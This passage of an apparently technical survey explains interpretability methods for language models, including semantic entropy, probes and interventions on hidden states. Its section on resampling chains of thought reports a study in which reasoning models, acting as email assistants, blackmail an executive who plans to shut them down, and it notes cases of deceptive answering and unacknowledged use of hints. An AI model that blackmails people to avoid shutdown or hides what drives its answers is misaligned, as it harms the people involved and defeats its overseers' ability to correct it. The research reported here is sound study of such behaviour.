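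$$H=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.90$$

in natural units (nats). Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

Forced decoding can compute $\Pr(x\mid u)$ for any response, but it doesn't generate responses. It is necessary to sample again if the archive holds only one response per prompt, but not if it already holds ten. Even ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's range of answers, since they have a 60% chance of missing an answer that the model gives 5% of the time. The sampling settings matter here, unlike in forced decoding, because they affect how varied the samples are.

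The clustering method depends on the kind of response. For computer code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups programs by what they do rather than by their text. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports that a Bayesian estimator needs 41% fewer samples on average to match the performance of other estimators.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues wanted to avoid sampling every time someone uses the detector. For each training question, they generated a greedy answer and kept a hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low groups at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires many samples, but nobody has to know the correct answers. At test time,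 the probe needs only one hidden state.

The hidden state can come from the last token of the response or of the prompt. A forced run recovers either one from stored text, so a researcher can reuse the labels from one set of samples to train probes at other layers and positions.

The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes on prompt states did only slightly worse than probes on response states. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe mostly recognised yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. A more convincing test added to each trivia question a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although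 its training data contained no such passages.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. They still did worse than sampling ten answers and computing the entropy itself.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes used the last prompt token. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

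| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of one answer | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

Replacing the samples with a probe lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. The correctness probe did as well as the semantic entropy probe or better. But Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so they didn't test the semantic entropy probe on other datasets, where Kossen and colleagues found it strongest. Each test set also had only about 150 questions.

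More sampling doesn't help if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Phillips and colleagues found many such cases with Qwen3 4B, whose semantic entropy was close to zero for many answers, both correct and incorrect. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.888 for this model, semantic entropy had 0.844, and the two combined had 0.910.

Semantic entropy also measures the uncertainty of the model that produced the samples, so it may be of little use for judging a response from another source. For example, low semantic entropy in Llama 3.3 70B's answers to a question doesn't show whether GPT-4's answer contains an unsupported claim. This may partly explain why Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of only 0.49 for semantic entropy probes on RAGTruth, whose responses came from other models, and 0.67 on HaluBench.

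### Predicting a response from its prompt

The last prompt token's state may carry information about more than the model's uncertainty. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks on prompt states to predict six properties of the response that followed:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal appears in a story
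- which option the model chooses after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether it correctly agrees or disagrees with a factual claim.

Dong and colleagues stored the prompt states, generated each response greedily and took the label from the finished text. The probes beat the random baselines on the last four properties, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. They also worked, though less well, on a second dataset for the same task. Within each model family, the probes predicted response length and the choice of animal better from larger models' prompt states. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

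A researcher with an archive of the model's own responses could run this kind of study without generating anything, by taking the labels from the text and the hidden states from a forced run. The researcher would need new samples if none of the archived responses had the property of interest, or if the question were about the range of responses the model could give.

Every sample from a given prompt starts from the same prompt states. If a model puts a fox in 60% of its stories for one prompt and a bear in the rest, no probe on those states can predict which animal the next story will have. Its best prediction is always "fox", which is right 60% of the time. Greedy decoding hides this limit because it gives only one response per prompt. A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the model has a plan, since a request for a detailed essay is already a good clue that the response will be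 long.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later positions, until the text revealed the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as planning, then local word-by-word writing, then a clearer plan. The dip could have a simpler cause. They seem to have used probes trained on prompt states throughout, but prompt and response states can encode information in different directions. Training a new probe at each position would test this and require only forced runs over the responses they already had.

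### Changing a state while the text stays fixed

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher changes the hidden state and observes what else changes. In a forced run, a change at one position can affect higher layers at that position and all later positions. The tokens stay the same, so the effect appears only in the probabilities. For a stored token $x_i$, it is

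$$\Delta_i=\ln\widetilde{\Pr}(x_i\mid u,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})-\ln\Pr(x_i\mid u,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $\widetilde{\Pr}$ is the probability after the change.

In the hurricane example, suppose changing a state lowers the probability of "11" from 40% to 5% and makes "nine" the most likely word. The forced run shows this change but still continues with "11". Every later probability is then conditioned on a summary that contains the wrong number, so the run can't show how the model would have finished the sentence after writing "nine".

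One pass is enough if the whole answer is a single token. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B whether statements were true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions called features. They ranked its 16,384 features twice, first by how closely they aligned with the weights of a linear probe for truth, then by how strongly they affected the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 11% to 14% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

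They then removed a set $S$ of features from the state at the last prompt token:

$$\tilde h=h-\sum_{i\in S}f_i d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Removing 16 features that were on both lists reversed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 reversed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, so a feature can strongly affect a probe's score but have very little effect on the model's answer.

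The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True".

Longer answers require free generation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models solve problems by writing a chain of thought, the reasoning text before an answer. They also gave each model a prompt that asked for only the answer. They replaced the last hidden state of this prompt with one from the chain, let the model generate, and checked whether the answer was right. On average, 17% of the chain's states produced a right answer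 in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B. Linear probes predicted which states would do so with mean AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80, respectively.

Forced decoding could recover the chain's hidden states from stored text, but the labels describe what the model writes after the replacement, and that text has to be generated. Each label takes a separate generation, one for each token at each layer. Llama's chains averaged 197 tokens, so testing three layers takes about 590 generations per question.

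Mehrafarin and Konstas also rotated the direct prompt's last state towards a direction built from the successful states and away from the unsuccessful ones. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote a full chain. With this change, Llama generated an average of 19 tokens per question, including short intermediate steps when it had to compute something. Forcing the bare answer straight after the prompt would have missed those steps. The method can't yet solve new problems, because building each direction requires knowing the question's right answer. Directions averaged over a whole task gave no improvement.

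Both experiments used greedy decoding. At a higher temperature, the text varies even if the researcher doesn't change the states, so measuring the effect of a change takes many responses with it and many without it.

### Sampling again from inside a chain of thought

A researcher may also want to know whether one sentence of reasoning affected the final decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that day, and it sometimes blackmails him. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and cut each chain before every sentence. At each cut, they forced the text before it and had the model generate 100 new continuations.

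Macar and colleagues measured the importance of a sentence in a model's reasoning by comparing the outcomes when it was present with those when the model wrote something different in its place. This can underestimate the sentence's importance, because the model may express the same idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole chain. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, taking about one to four attempts, and had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences in which the model planned blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers don't consider this definitive evidence about self-preservation, since a model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation.

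The researchers also tested whether handwritten edits can replace re-sampling. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some from the same model's other chains. For the re-sampled version, they drew many next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often the model, right after an insertion, continued as if it weren't there or changed the plan, in this scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing.

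| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Re-sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The models ignored re-sampled sentences at most about half as often as other insertions, but in the blackmail scenario they changed their plans only slightly more often. The difference in final decisions was larger. Re-sampled sentences reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the other insertions mostly had effects near zero. The model's own sentences from other chains worked no better than handwritten ones, so a sentence apparently has to fit the reasoning before it, not just come from the same model.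 Re-sampled sentences may also be more specific to the situation, which could make them more persuasive.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They selected chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the opening sentences of each chain. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model finished with the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. Two forced runs over such a chain, one with the hint and one without, would show which words the hint made more likely, but not how much each sentence contributed to the final answer.

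Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the compute it requires. For a 1,000-token chain with 50 sentences of equal length, sampling 100 continuations from every sentence generates about 2.5 million tokens, whereas a forced run processes the 1,000 tokens in one parallel pass. If the question is about a type of sentence in general, spreading the samples over many chains takes less compute. When Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B judges résumés, they continued each chain only once from each sentence and averaged over similar sentences from 500 chains per version of a résumé.

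### What each question needs

The table assumes an ordinary causal transformer and an archive with one response per prompt, written by the model under study.

| Question | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Do the response's states show an error that annotators marked? | Forced decoding |
| How probable was the stored response? | Forced decoding |
| Do the prompt's states predict a property of the stored response? | Forced decoding |
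| How much do the model's answers to a prompt vary in meaning? | New samples |
| Can a probe predict that variation from one state? | Both: samples for the labels, forced decoding for the states |
| Does changing a state change a one-token answer? | Forced decoding with the changed state |
| Does changing a state change a longer answer? | New samples, plus forced decoding if the new state comes from stored text |
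| Did a sentence of reasoning affect the final answer? | Both: a forced opening and new continuations |
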